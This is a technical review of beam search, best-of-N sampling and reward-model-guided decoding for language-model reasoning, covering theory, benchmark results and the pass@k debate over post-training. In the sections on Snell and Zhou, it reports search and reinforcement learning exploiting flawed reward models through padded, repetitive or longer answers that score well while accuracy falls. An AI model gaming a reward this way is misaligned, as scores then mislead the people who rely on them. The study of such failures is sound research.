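The numbers are also rough, because the square-root expression overstates the bonus in small pools. Dalal and colleagues give a more exact expression, under which the bonus for 15 wrong candidates is about 1.8σ. With that expression, the largest useful pool for a ratio of 2.33 is about 60 rather than 16, and the width is 7 rather than 4.

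### Why nothing goes wrong at the limit

The formula compares the correct candidate's expected score with the expected score of the highest-scoring wrong one. But accuracy depends on how often the correct candidate scores highest, and whether selection helps depends on how that rate compares with the accuracy without selection.

Suppose Δ = 0, so that the scores don't distinguish the correct candidate from the others. Each of the n candidates then has the highest score with probability 1/n. Now add a positive Δ to the correct candidate's score. It still ranks first in every case where it did before, and it now ranks first in some others too. Selecting by score is therefore more likely to pick the correct candidate than a random draw from the same pool, which picks it with probability 1/n. This holds for any pool size and any amount of noise.

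The table shows how large the difference is, calculated from Dalal and colleagues' assumptions.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful pool | Actual pool | Correct candidate scores highest | Random draw is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 16 | 26% | 6% |
| 2.33 | 16 | 16 | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 69% | 1% |

In the second row, the pool is six times the supposed limit, and the scorer still ranks the correct candidate first four times as often as chance. A beam search does better because it only has to keep the correct candidate, not rank it first. If it keeps the top four of 16, the correct candidate survives about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if the four were chosen at random.

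Dalal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of choosing a wrong candidate. That limit rises to 100 per cent as the pool approaches the largest useful size, and a limit of 100 per cent rules nothing out. They acknowledge that their analysis is pessimistic and describe the resulting width as a lower limit on the safe width, which seems right. But they also write that search beyond that width degrades performance, which the proof doesn't support.

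Accuracy in the table falls from 63 to 26 per cent when the pool grows from 3 to 16 because the assumptions allow only one correct candidate however large the pool is, which also lowers the accuracy of a random draw. A real beam can behave like this if it lists the only correct answer at width 2 and every further candidate is wrong. Accuracy then starts to fall with the first extra wrong candidate, and the trend does not change at the pool size given by the formula.

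If the candidates are independent samples, a larger pool also contains more correct ones. For a model that answers correctly one time in 16 and a scorer whose Δ/σ is 1, the same kind of calculation shows that the highest-scoring answer is right 6 per cent of the time with one sample, 23 per cent with 16 and 57 per cent with 1,000. Following the formula would have meant stopping at two samples.

### What it takes for more candidates to do harm

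*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general answer for best-of-N selection, which draws N independent samples and returns the one with the highest score. The analysis uses the scorer's ROC curve, which plots the share of all correct answers that are accepted against the share of all wrong answers that are accepted, as the score needed for acceptance is gradually lowered. The curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper, if a higher score is always at least as good a sign of correctness as a lower one.

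Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is concave, accuracy never falls as N grows. Dalal and colleagues assume normal errors with the same σ for every candidate, which makes the curve concave. Under their model, a larger pool of independent samples therefore never lowers accuracy.

For very large N, Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy approaches

s × π / (s × π + 1 − π)

where π is the accuracy of a single sample and s is the slope at the start of the curve. The slope says how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. If the model is right half the time, a slope of 9 leads to 90 per cent accuracy, a slope of 1 to 50 per cent, and a slope of 0.25 to 20 per cent. Heavy sampling therefore ends up worse than a single answer only if s is below 1, so that wrong answers are more likely than correct ones to reach the very top.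 A method that keeps sampling until some answer passes a strict threshold approaches the same accuracy, which suggests that the ceiling comes from the scorer and not from the way of selecting.

A scorer can have this fault even if it gives correct answers higher scores on average. Suppose that the model is right half the time, and that correct answers have a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Picking the best-scoring of three samples raises accuracy from 50 to 59 per cent, but accuracy falls to 47 per cent with ten samples and 11 per cent with 100. Most wrong answers score badly, but a few score extremely well, and a large pool nearly always contains one of them.

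Selection can end up worse than no selection only if the errors in the scores depend on the answers, so that some wrong answers reliably get high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also treat a score as true quality plus error, and study the average quality of the answers that pass an ever higher threshold. When the error is independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, average quality keeps rising. When the error is independent but extreme errors are common, high scores mostly reflect luck, and average quality falls back to that of an unselected answer, but not below it. Kwa and colleagues say that independence does seem to fail in practice.

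When the scorer is the model's own probability, a familiar example of such answers is a translation that is too short or empty. In dialogue, *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) found that beam search produced text with far higher probability under the model than text written by people. A search that keeps looking for higher probability will therefore pass over human-like replies.

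*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) describes a more general pattern that includes the translations into the wrong language. As the beam widens, more of the returned sequences contain a very unlikely token near the start, followed by very predictable ones. In English-to-German translation, a beam of width 5 chose a different first token from greedy decoding in 386 outputs, of which 200 were better than the greedy translation and 169 were worse. At larger widths, the additional early departures from the greedy choice mostly made the output worse. BLEU rose from 25.3 with greedy decoding to 26.1 at width 5, then fell to 21.4 at width 250. When Cohen and Beck barred tokens that were too far below the most probable one, the decline disappeared.

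A systematic preference for fluent but wrong steps fits Dalal and colleagues' results better than their own theory, which assumes equal random errors at each cut. With the model's probabilities as the scorer, two of their three models did worse at width 4 than with no search. Such a preference could cause that drop, but equal random errors would not be expected to.

Errors can also build up over a solution, which an analysis of a single cut misses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in a step-by-step scorer can grow into complete failure by the end of a generation.

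A test with small pools can't rule any of this out. Early gains depend mostly on how the scorer treats its lowest-rated answers, and later gains on how it treats its highest-rated ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any scorer whose accuracy levels off below 100 per cent, there are others whose accuracy matches it as closely as you like up to a chosen number of samples, N, and then goes to 0 or to 100 per cent as N grows. On one school mathematics problem, their scorers had almost the same accuracy up to three samples but clearly different accuracy beyond that. A pilot run at width 2, as Dalal and colleagues suggest, can show that a scorer is useful at that width, but it gives little idea of how the scorer will do at width 50.

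### Why beam search can need fewer samples

Even a perfect scorer can't select a correct answer that isn't among the candidates. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a sampling method's performance depends on both the scorer's ROC curve and how readily the model generates good answers. He et al. concentrate on generation, which they measure with "coverage coefficients". These are different from coverage in the sense of the share of problems with a correct candidate.

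The token-level coefficient is one over the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, assuming that everything before it is correct:

C_t = 1 / P(correct token t | correct tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 0.02 has a coefficient of 50, so it takes 50 samples on average to draw it once. The sequence-level coefficient is the product of the token coefficients, which equals one over the probability of the whole answer, and it grows exponentially with length. If every correct token has a probability of 0.9, each C_t is only about 1.1, but the product is about 8 for a 20-token answer and about 1.4 billion for a 200-token answer.

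Sampling whole answers would therefore take about 1.4 billion attempts, on average, to produce that exact 200-token answer once. Beam search can build the answer one token at a time, so the number of samples it needs at each step depends on the individual tokens.

The comparison is biased toward beam search because it assumes that only one exact sequence is correct. A model can usually write a correct solution in a huge number of ways, and a sampler needs to produce only one of them. He et al. extend their results to problems with several correct answers by following just one of those answers through the search, and they note that this does not use the combined probability of the rest.

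### Plain and filtered beam search

The version of beam search that He et al. study is unusual because it has no access to the model's probabilities and has to estimate them. For each partial answer, it samples N next tokens and counts how often each one comes up. It then keeps the b partial answers with the highest estimated probability. At the end, a separate reward model scores the finished answers and picks one.

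They prove that plain beam search can fail badly in this setting. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1/50 at each of the first two steps, and an enormous number of wrong first tokens share the rest equally. Each wrong first token leads to one of two continuations with probability 0.5 each. With 150 samples, the correct first token appears about three times, and nearly 150 wrong ones appear once each. A wrong token that appears once gets an estimated probability of 1/150, although its true probability is close to zero. After the second step, the correct path has an estimated probability of about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, while a typical wrong path has 1/150 × 0.5 = 0.0033. Enough wrong paths score this high to push the correct one out of any beam up to 75 wide.

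In some constructed cases, plain beam search loses the correct answer at least half the time unless N is more than C²/16, where C is the token-level coefficient. These cases need a vocabulary much larger than C⁴, which is over six million tokens even when C is 50, while LLaMA 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000. Ordinary beam search, which uses exact probabilities, wouldn't make this mistake.

Their remedy, confidence-filtered beam search, drops any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold before it ranks the partial answers. In the example, a threshold just under 0.02 removes the tokens that appeared only once. They prove that a number of samples nearly proportional to C is enough with the filter, while the plain version may need C². The ideal threshold depends on the probability of the correct token, which nobody knows in advance, so their practical version sets the threshold to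 a fixed fraction of the most common token's frequency.

The constants in the proof are large. Even under the most favourable conditions, the guarantee requires at least 48 × C × log(2C) samples per partial answer once C is above about 4. When C is 50, that is about 11,000 samples, while the failure result for plain beam search applies only up to 156. The two theorems therefore establish an advantage for filtering only when the correct token is rarer than about one in 7,400.

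In practice the filter gave a small improvement with far fewer samples. He and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 matrices, drawing 12 tokens per partial answer. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Method | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 37.2 | 48.2 | 53.6 |
| Filtered, best of six thresholds | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

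Widening the beam from 2 to 8 added about 16 points, and filtering added at most three. The wider beams used more compute, and the reward model that chose the final answer had 7 billion parameters, so not all of the gain reflects what the smaller model could do alone. Best-of-N sampling solved 33.2 per cent with about the same compute as the beams of width 2.

The sequence-level coefficient also comes back at the end of the theory. The guarantee limits how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and part of that limit is

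2 × √(sequence-level coefficient × average squared error of the reward model)

For the 200-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, this term is below 1 only if the average squared error is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neither more samples nor a wider beam reduces it, and He and colleagues prove that some term of this form is unavoidable in the worst case. Beam search avoids the exponential growth when finding the answer, but that growth remains in the guarantee for recognising the answer.

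### What the guarantee requires of the correct answer

The guarantee also depends on a condition that He and colleagues call prefix competitiveness. A prefix is the first t tokens of an answer. For some fixed κ above zero, every length t and every wrong prefix of that length, the condition requires

[log P(correct prefix) − log P(wrong prefix)] / t ≥ κ

For every t, the first t tokens of the correct answer must be the most probable sequence of t tokens, by a margin that grows with t.

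This requirement is strong because it means the correct token must be the model's first choice at every step. At any length, the correct prefix and a prefix that differs only in the last token share the same probability up to that token. The shared part cancels when the two are compared, so the correct last token must be more probable than any alternative. Greedy decoding with exact probabilities would then return the correct answer, and a wider beam would reveal no latent ability. The search in He and colleagues' paper is difficult only because it has to estimate the probabilities. Their simulations build in the same assumption by defining the correct answer as the most probable one.

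The condition fails, for example, when the correct token has a probability of 1/8 and a wrong one has 7/8. A beam of width 1 then loses the correct token at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws, and drawing more makes the loss more likely. A beam of width 2 could keep both tokens.

A relaxed version of the condition, given in an appendix, is more relevant to latent answers. With a beam of width b, up to b − 1 wrong prefixes at each length can be at least as probable as the correct one, provided that the correct one is clearly more probable than the rest. In the five-answer example from the beginning, B1 was the most probable answer, but its first token, B, had a probability of 0.4 and A had 0.6. This breaks the original condition at the first step but satisfies the relaxed condition at width 2, because A is the only wrong prefix more probable than the correct one.

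So beam search keeps a latent answer only if the answer's prefix ranks within the beam width at every length. The answer's probability limits how low that rank can be. If an answer has probability p, each of its prefixes has probability at least p, and at most 1/p prefixes of the same length can be that probable, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. With exact probabilities, a beam of width 1/p will always keep the answer, and a much narrower beam is often enough.

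If the first token of a factual one-word answer has a probability of 0.001 and the remaining tokens are nearly certain, a sampler needs about 1,000 attempts on average to produce it. A beam may need to be up to 1,000 wide, depending on how many other first tokens are more probable, so beam search may have little advantage over sampling. The filter and Cohen and Beck's ban on improbable tokens would both make this answer harder to find, because they are meant to remove sequences with an unlikely start and a predictable continuation.

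A long solution with a few close calls is different. Suppose it has 200 tokens and the model gives 197 of them a probability of 0.9. At the other three, it gives the correct token 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6. Greedy decoding goes wrong at the first of the three. A sampler would need about 16 billion attempts to produce this exact solution. But if the wrong paths continue just as predictably as the correct one, the three choices create only eight leading candidates, and a beam of width 8 keeps them all. The correct solution ranks last of the eight, so a verifier has to pick it out. If the wrong tokens lead to less predictable text, the correct solution moves up and may rank first without a verifier. If they lead to more predictable text, additional wrong paths can outrank the correct solution, and a beam of width 8 may drop it.

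## Experiments that change the scorer and the width on reasoning problems

When researchers widen a beam on reasoning problems, the result depends mostly on the scorer. When the scorer is the language model's own probability, accuracy has stayed flat or fallen. When it is a separately trained model, more candidates usually help at first, and whether they keep helping depends on how the scorer was trained. But a trained scorer adds its own knowledge, which makes it harder to tell what the language model could do on its own.

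### The same search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested both kinds of scorer on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote their solutions in steps of about a paragraph. At width 1, each model sampled one solution.

The first scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, so preferring low perplexity means preferring a high average log-probability per token. The second was Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that estimated the probability that the latest step was correct. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over subjects.

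| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

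With perplexity as the scorer, Qwen gained nothing at width 4, while Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9. With the reward model, Qwen gained 3.4 points, Llama 6.2 and Mistral 8.9. The models, questions and search procedure were the same in both halves of the table, so the scorer must account for most of the difference.

The losses are less certain than the gains. Judging by the published standard errors, the gains are each about twice their margin of error, and the losses are 1.2 to 1.5 times theirs. The standard errors include differences between subjects, which affect every width alike, so comparing the widths question by question might give a clearer answer.

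The computing budget limited the experiment to a maximum width of 4, so nobody knows at what width the reward-model curves would have changed direction. At width 4, one subject with one random seed took about a week on one graphics card. The experiment also can't confirm the formula for the largest useful width, because Dalal and colleagues read the useful widths off these same accuracy curves.

The baselines also lack a comparison at equal compute. A beam of width 4 samples 16 candidate steps for every step of the single solution it is compared with. The reward model might have done just as well choosing among 16 finished solutions. The gains are good evidence that the scorer helps, but they don't show that searching step by step was better than using the same compute another way.

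To see how perplexity goes wrong, Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and wrongly at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better scores. But a search for high scores will tend to return higher-scoring answers whether they are right or wrong, so we would need the same comparison for questions that the wider beam put right. A more useful finding is that in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart, on a scale where complete solutions differed by several points. Perplexity therefore often gave the search almost no basis for choosing between them.

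Perplexity may have done worse as a scorer because it was computed from the average log-probability of the question and solution together. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own sentences than to someone else's question, so extra sentences in the solution can raise the average without improving the argument. A different score based on the model's own probability might do better.

### Token-level beams on competition problems

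*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied larger models and much longer solutions. It tested eight open models, with up to 235 billion parameters, on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Most of the models were reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. The beam search ranked partial answers by the probability the model assigned to them.

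Wider beams never gave a lasting improvement. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models, accuracy fell sharply once the width exceeded 2. It fell more gradually for models without special training in reasoning, and levelled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

Voting over eight sampled answers is a fair comparison for beam search at width 8, because it uses a similar number of tokens for most of the models. This table converts the published AIME percentages into problems solved out of 60.

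| Model | Beam of width 8 | Vote among 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 49 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 49 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 35 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 18 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 15 | 23 |

On AIME, beam search scored lower than voting for every model. On GPQA, the two methods were never more than five points apart, and beam search was slightly ahead for QwQ-32B. Beam search's worst AIME result, for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, may partly reflect a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. That model's beams averaged 4,100 tokens, so many probably reached the limit before finishing, while a vote can still succeed when only some of its eight answers finish.

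It isn't clear how Agarwal and colleagues ran these beams. They used a commercial service, DeepInfra, and said they had kept to methods that suit such a service. But their earlier paper, *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), classed beam search as unsuitable for commercial services and therefore left it out for DeepSeek-R1. DeepInfra's documentation for its text-completion service, *Openai Completions*, lists sampling settings, the log-probabilities of top tokens and a maximum of four sequences per request, but no beam search option. The service may have offered other options in 2025.

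A customer could build a beam from outside by requesting the top next tokens for each partial answer, one position at a time. This is possible but very laborious: QwQ-32B's beams averaged 13,400 tokens, so a width of 8 would take about 107,000 requests per question. An easier substitute, such as sampling eight answers and returning the most probable, would not be beam search. The reported token totals are almost exactly eight times the length of one answer, which is what a real beam of width 8 would produce, but someone could also have calculated them instead of counting.

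The earlier paper also reports different results for QwQ-32B. With a beam apparently of width 4, judging by its token counts, the model scored 80.0, 66.7 and 78.6 per cent on the three AIME sets, compared with 79.2, 60.0 and 69.2 per cent for a single sampled answer. One problem is worth almost seven points on the two smaller sets, so this isn't evidence that the beam helped, but it doesn't fit well with a sharp fall beyond width 2.

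The general finding still seems likely to be right, because it holds for seven models and agrees with the perplexity results. The exact shape of the decline is much less certain until someone repeats the test by running the models on their own machines.

Both experiments also bear on a proposal by He and colleagues. When no reliable reward model is available, they suggest returning the finished answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and they prove a guarantee for this method that doesn't require a reward model. The guarantee holds only if the correct answer is the most probable one, which is the assumption most in doubt on reasoning problems.

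### When a larger budget exploits the reward model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a trained scorer can fail as well. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, they tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. They trained their first reward model on a public set of human judgements about another model's solutions, and even simple best-of-N selection found wrong answers that it scored highly. They then trained one on PaLM 2's own solutions, with automatic labels for each step.

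Their search starts with N candidate first steps, keeps the best N/M, and samples M continuations from each to get back to N. They compared it with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often fell behind.

The averages hide a split by difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 samples:

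- On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget rose, while best-of-N didn't.
- On the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N.
- On the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

Their explanation is that the model already solves easy problems often, so more intensive search mainly exploits flaws in the scorer. Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive, unhelpful steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On moderately hard problems, the model rarely reaches a correct solution unaided, and the scorer can guide it towards one. Results on the hardest problems suggest a limit to how much guidance can help, since the scorer can only choose among steps that the model proposes.

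Snell and colleagues also tested a search that looks ahead. Before scoring a step, it let the model continue for up to three more steps and scored the result. At equal compute, this generally did worse than the other methods, even though looking ahead should give better estimates. Part of the reason is that three steps of lookahead quadruple the compute needed for each candidate. Snell and colleagues also suspect that a stronger search exploits the scorer more.

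*From Correctness to Utility* (Zhou, Cao and Ye, 2026) shows how much the scorer's training matters at large budgets. The search samples N candidates, then keeps and extends the highest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems for three of the four scorers compared in the paper.

| Model | Scorer | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 43.2 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 |
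| Llama-3.1-8B | Conditional | 50.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gain-based | 57.4 | 60.0 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 66.4 | 68.4 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Conditional | 67.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gain-based | 71.8 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

With the standard process reward model, which judges each step separately, Llama's accuracy rose slightly between budgets of 4 and 8, then fell by almost half by a budget of 100. Someone who had tested only the two smallest budgets would have chosen a wider search. Dorner and colleagues proved that this could happen, and here it happened in an ordinary experiment rather than a constructed case.

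The conditional scorer was trained on the same kind of step labels, but it links the scores of successive steps to the final outcome. Llama's accuracy with it rose at every budget. The gap of more than 40 points at a budget of 100 can't come from the labels, so it probably comes from how the scorer was trained on them.

Zhou and colleagues' own scorer starts from a different question. Instead of asking whether a partial solution is correct, it estimates how much that partial solution would help someone finish:

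gain = P(solved, given the problem and the partial solution) − P(solved, given the problem alone)

To measure this, they had six small models attempt each problem eight times with the partial solution and eight times without it. They adjusted the gains for each model's usual range, averaged them across the six models, and trained the scorer to prefer the more helpful of two partial solutions. A correct but pointless step earns little by this measure, which should make padding less rewarding. In a separate experiment, they used the standard scorer to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model learned to write longer answers that scored well, while its accuracy dropped.

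Dalal and colleagues' reward model also came from Math-Shepherd, and their curves were still rising at their widest beam, which compared 16 candidates at a time. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Llama's decline with a standard scorer began somewhere between 8 and 20. The two searches differ too much to match their budgets exactly, but the rise at 16 candidates is little evidence against a decline by 100.

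### Scorers for long reasoning

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. A scorer that treats everything after the first error as lost would prune such a solution too early. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore train a scorer to estimate two numbers at every step. One is the probability α that the step breaks reasoning that was sound before it. The other is the probability β that the step repairs reasoning that was not. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, the new probability is

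p(new) = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

A solution that has gone wrong may have a p of only 0.2. If its next step has an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.9, p rises to 0.91, making the search more likely to keep the solution. Beam search did 5.6 per cent better on average with a scorer built on a 4-billion-parameter model than with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a popular 7-billion-parameter reward model.

*Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small two-layer network as the scorer. The paper's method, Gambit, runs a fixed number of solutions in parallel. At the end of each passage of reasoning, the network takes the main model's internal state as input and estimates how promising the solution is. At regular intervals, Gambit stops the lowest-scoring solutions and starts new branches from the highest-scoring ones. Early scores are unreliable, so a solution has to reach a minimum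 length before it can branch. Gambit chooses the final answer by a vote among the finished solutions, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

On one hard AIME problem, about four of 64 independent attempts were correct. Yang and colleagues paused 64 attempts midway, took the one that the small network ranked highest, and continued it 64 times. About 56 of the continuations were correct. On another problem, the same procedure raised the number of correct answers from about one to 25. These are chosen examples, and the gains over whole tests are smaller. Gambit scored up to 3.3 points higher on AIME 2025, or one problem in 30, than methods that stop poor solutions without replacing them, and up to 6.7 points higher on another competition. It also used up to 68.5 per cent fewer tokens than ordinary parallel sampling.

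In both AIME examples, the model had already solved the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The search made this rare success common, but it did not solve a problem that the model had failed in all 64.

### Why the studies disagree

The scorer is the best-supported explanation because two experiments changed it while keeping the generating model and the search fixed. The studies also differ in several other ways at once, so the effects of those differences are harder to separate.

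One factor is the unit of search, which can be a token or a whole step. In a token-level beam, a few unimportant choices of wording can fill the beam. If two phrasings are about equally likely at each of three points in a paragraph, there are eight versions, and a beam of width 8 may hold eight copies of one idea. Over an answer of 13,000 tokens, the surviving candidates will usually share nearly all of their text. A search over sampled steps is more likely to compare different ideas. But Dalal and colleagues' perplexity beams also worked on whole steps and still didn't help, so a larger unit can't make up for a poor scorer.

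The model's own probability is probably a less useful score for long solutions. A solution thousands of tokens long contains many choices of wording that affect its total probability but not its answer. It also has more room to recover from a bad step, so an early score is a weaker guide to whether the answer will be correct. Gambit succeeded on long solutions, but it differs from Agarwal and colleagues' beams in its scorer, its unit of search and its final vote, so we can't tell which of these explains its success.

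Training may matter as well. Agarwal and colleagues link the sharpest declines to models whose reinforcement learning favoured short solutions. The evidence is thin because they studied only six reasoning models, and one of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, behaved unlike DeepSeek-R1 even though it learned to reason from R1's solutions.

### Whose ability a guided beam measures

A small model with guided beam search can come close to a much larger one. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as its scorer, with Qwen2.5-32B answering alone. The tests were GSM8K (school-level problems), MATH-500, and the much harder OlympiadBench. The scores are percentages.

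| Test | 3B alone | 3B, budget 4 | 3B, budget 8 | 32B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5 | 27.2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |

With a budget of 8, the 3B model closed about four fifths of the gap on the two harder tests and came out slightly ahead on the easiest. Following Snell and colleagues' settings, the search sampled four continuations of each surviving solution, so it kept only two solutions at a budget of 8 and one at a budget of 4. Most of the improvement came from picking the best of four next steps and continuing from it.

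Doubling the budget raised the MATH-500 score by about two points. That gain may be noise, because software changes that should have barely affected the answers moved the score by up to three points. However, the larger budget did better on all three tests.

This comparison does not show that the 3B model has nearly the mathematical ability of the 32B one. The scorer is more than twice the size of the model it guides, and its developers trained it specifically to judge mathematics. The two together have about 10 billion parameters. The 32B model had no scorer or search, and might have gained from both.

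A simple calculation shows how much a step-by-step scorer can contribute. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the solution. One attempt succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. Using a perfect scorer to select from four finished attempts raises this to 0.4 per cent. Using the same scorer to select from four candidates at every step raises it to 52 per cent, for the same amount of generated text. The model writes all the text in each case, so the improvement comes from separating good steps from bad ones at every stage.

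The generating model still has to supply good steps. If it got each step right only once in a hundred tries, a search with a small beam would almost never find a complete solution, even with a perfect scorer. So success with a small guided beam shows that correct steps are among the generator's more likely ones, but not that the generator could recognise them.

Three comparisons would help show how much the generator and the scorer each contribute. Researchers could replace the scorer's choices with random ones, count the problems the generator solves at least once in the same number of unguided attempts, and test how well the scorer's underlying model solves the problems itself. Jeong and colleagues report none of these because they aimed to make guided search faster.

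Zhou and colleagues partly tested the case where the scorer is weaker than the generator. They used their scorer, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, to choose among finished solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, which they describe as stronger than any of the models behind the scorer. Accuracy still rose with the number of candidates. A weaker scorer is unlikely to be supplying the solutions, so more of the gain here is due to the generator. The scorer also produced large gains with Llama-3.1-8B, but these are harder to interpret because the scorer comes from a newer model that may be better at mathematics than Llama.

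Gambit falls between having a model score its own solutions and using an outside scorer. Like the probe in *Inside-Out*, its small network has its own weights but takes only the main model's internal state as input, so that state must already contain the information that distinguishes promising solutions.

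## Repeated sampling and the dispute over what post-training adds

The results of a search guided by a trained scorer depend on both the language model and the scorer. To find out what a language model can produce by itself, researchers often draw many complete answers from it and check whether any is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did far better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. The researchers concluded that the training had only made existing abilities more reliable.

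Later experiments mostly support this for ordinary training runs, though in a few, the post-trained model found solutions that the original model almost never found in a thousand attempts. Researchers also disagree about how many of the original models' extra successes were luck.

### How samples differ from a beam

Unlike the candidates in a beam, independent samples can repeat, but they don't compete with each other, so nothing cuts off a solution halfway.

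Samples also make coverage easier to measure. A beam of width 100 doesn't show what a beam of width 50 would have found, because the narrower beam makes different cuts. A single set of n samples, however, gives an estimate for every number of attempts k up to n. If c of the n samples are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

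Suppose we draw four samples and one is correct. There are six ways to pick two of the four, and three of those pairs leave out the correct one, so the formula estimates pass@2 as 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A simpler method treats the observed success rate of 1/4 as the true one and computes 1 − (3/4)² = 0.44. On average, the simpler method's estimate is too low, while the formula's is correct.

A test score is the average over the test's problems, so two models' curves can cross as the number of attempts grows. Imagine a base model that solves each of ten problems on 5 per cent of attempts, and a trained model that always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5 per cent and the trained model 70 per cent. With 64 attempts, the base model scores 96 per cent and the trained model still scores 70 per cent.

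The estimate is noisiest when k equals n, the number of samples drawn per problem, because a problem then counts as solved if even one sample succeeds. Yue and colleagues drew only as many samples as their largest k. On a test of 30 problems, one lucky sample on an otherwise unsolved problem adds 3.3 percentage points to the score at that k.

### Reasoning hidden behind the first token

Ordinary sampling can still miss solutions that a small change in decoding would find. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) tested models on plain questions, without asking them to reason step by step. One question was how many apples two people have in total if one has three and the other has two more. Greedy decoding began with "5" and answered "5 apples". When the answer began with "I" or "You" instead, the model worked through the sum and got 8.

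Their method takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily. It then chooses among the ten results by the model's confidence in the final answer:

confidence = average over the answer's tokens of [P(most likely token) − P(second most likely token)]

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for Mistral-7B.

| Decoding method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Beam of width 10 | 6.7% |
| One sample, temperature 0.7 | 7.5% |
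| Greedy decoding | 9.9% |
| Vote among 10 samples | 12.9% |
| Ten first tokens, chosen by confidence | 25.1% |

A beam of width 10 also starts with ten first tokens, but from the second step on it keeps only the ten most likely sequences overall, and these can soon all come from a few likely openings. Branching at the first token continues every opening to a finished answer. Sampling rarely picks the useful openings, because the model puts most of its probability on tokens that begin a direct answer.

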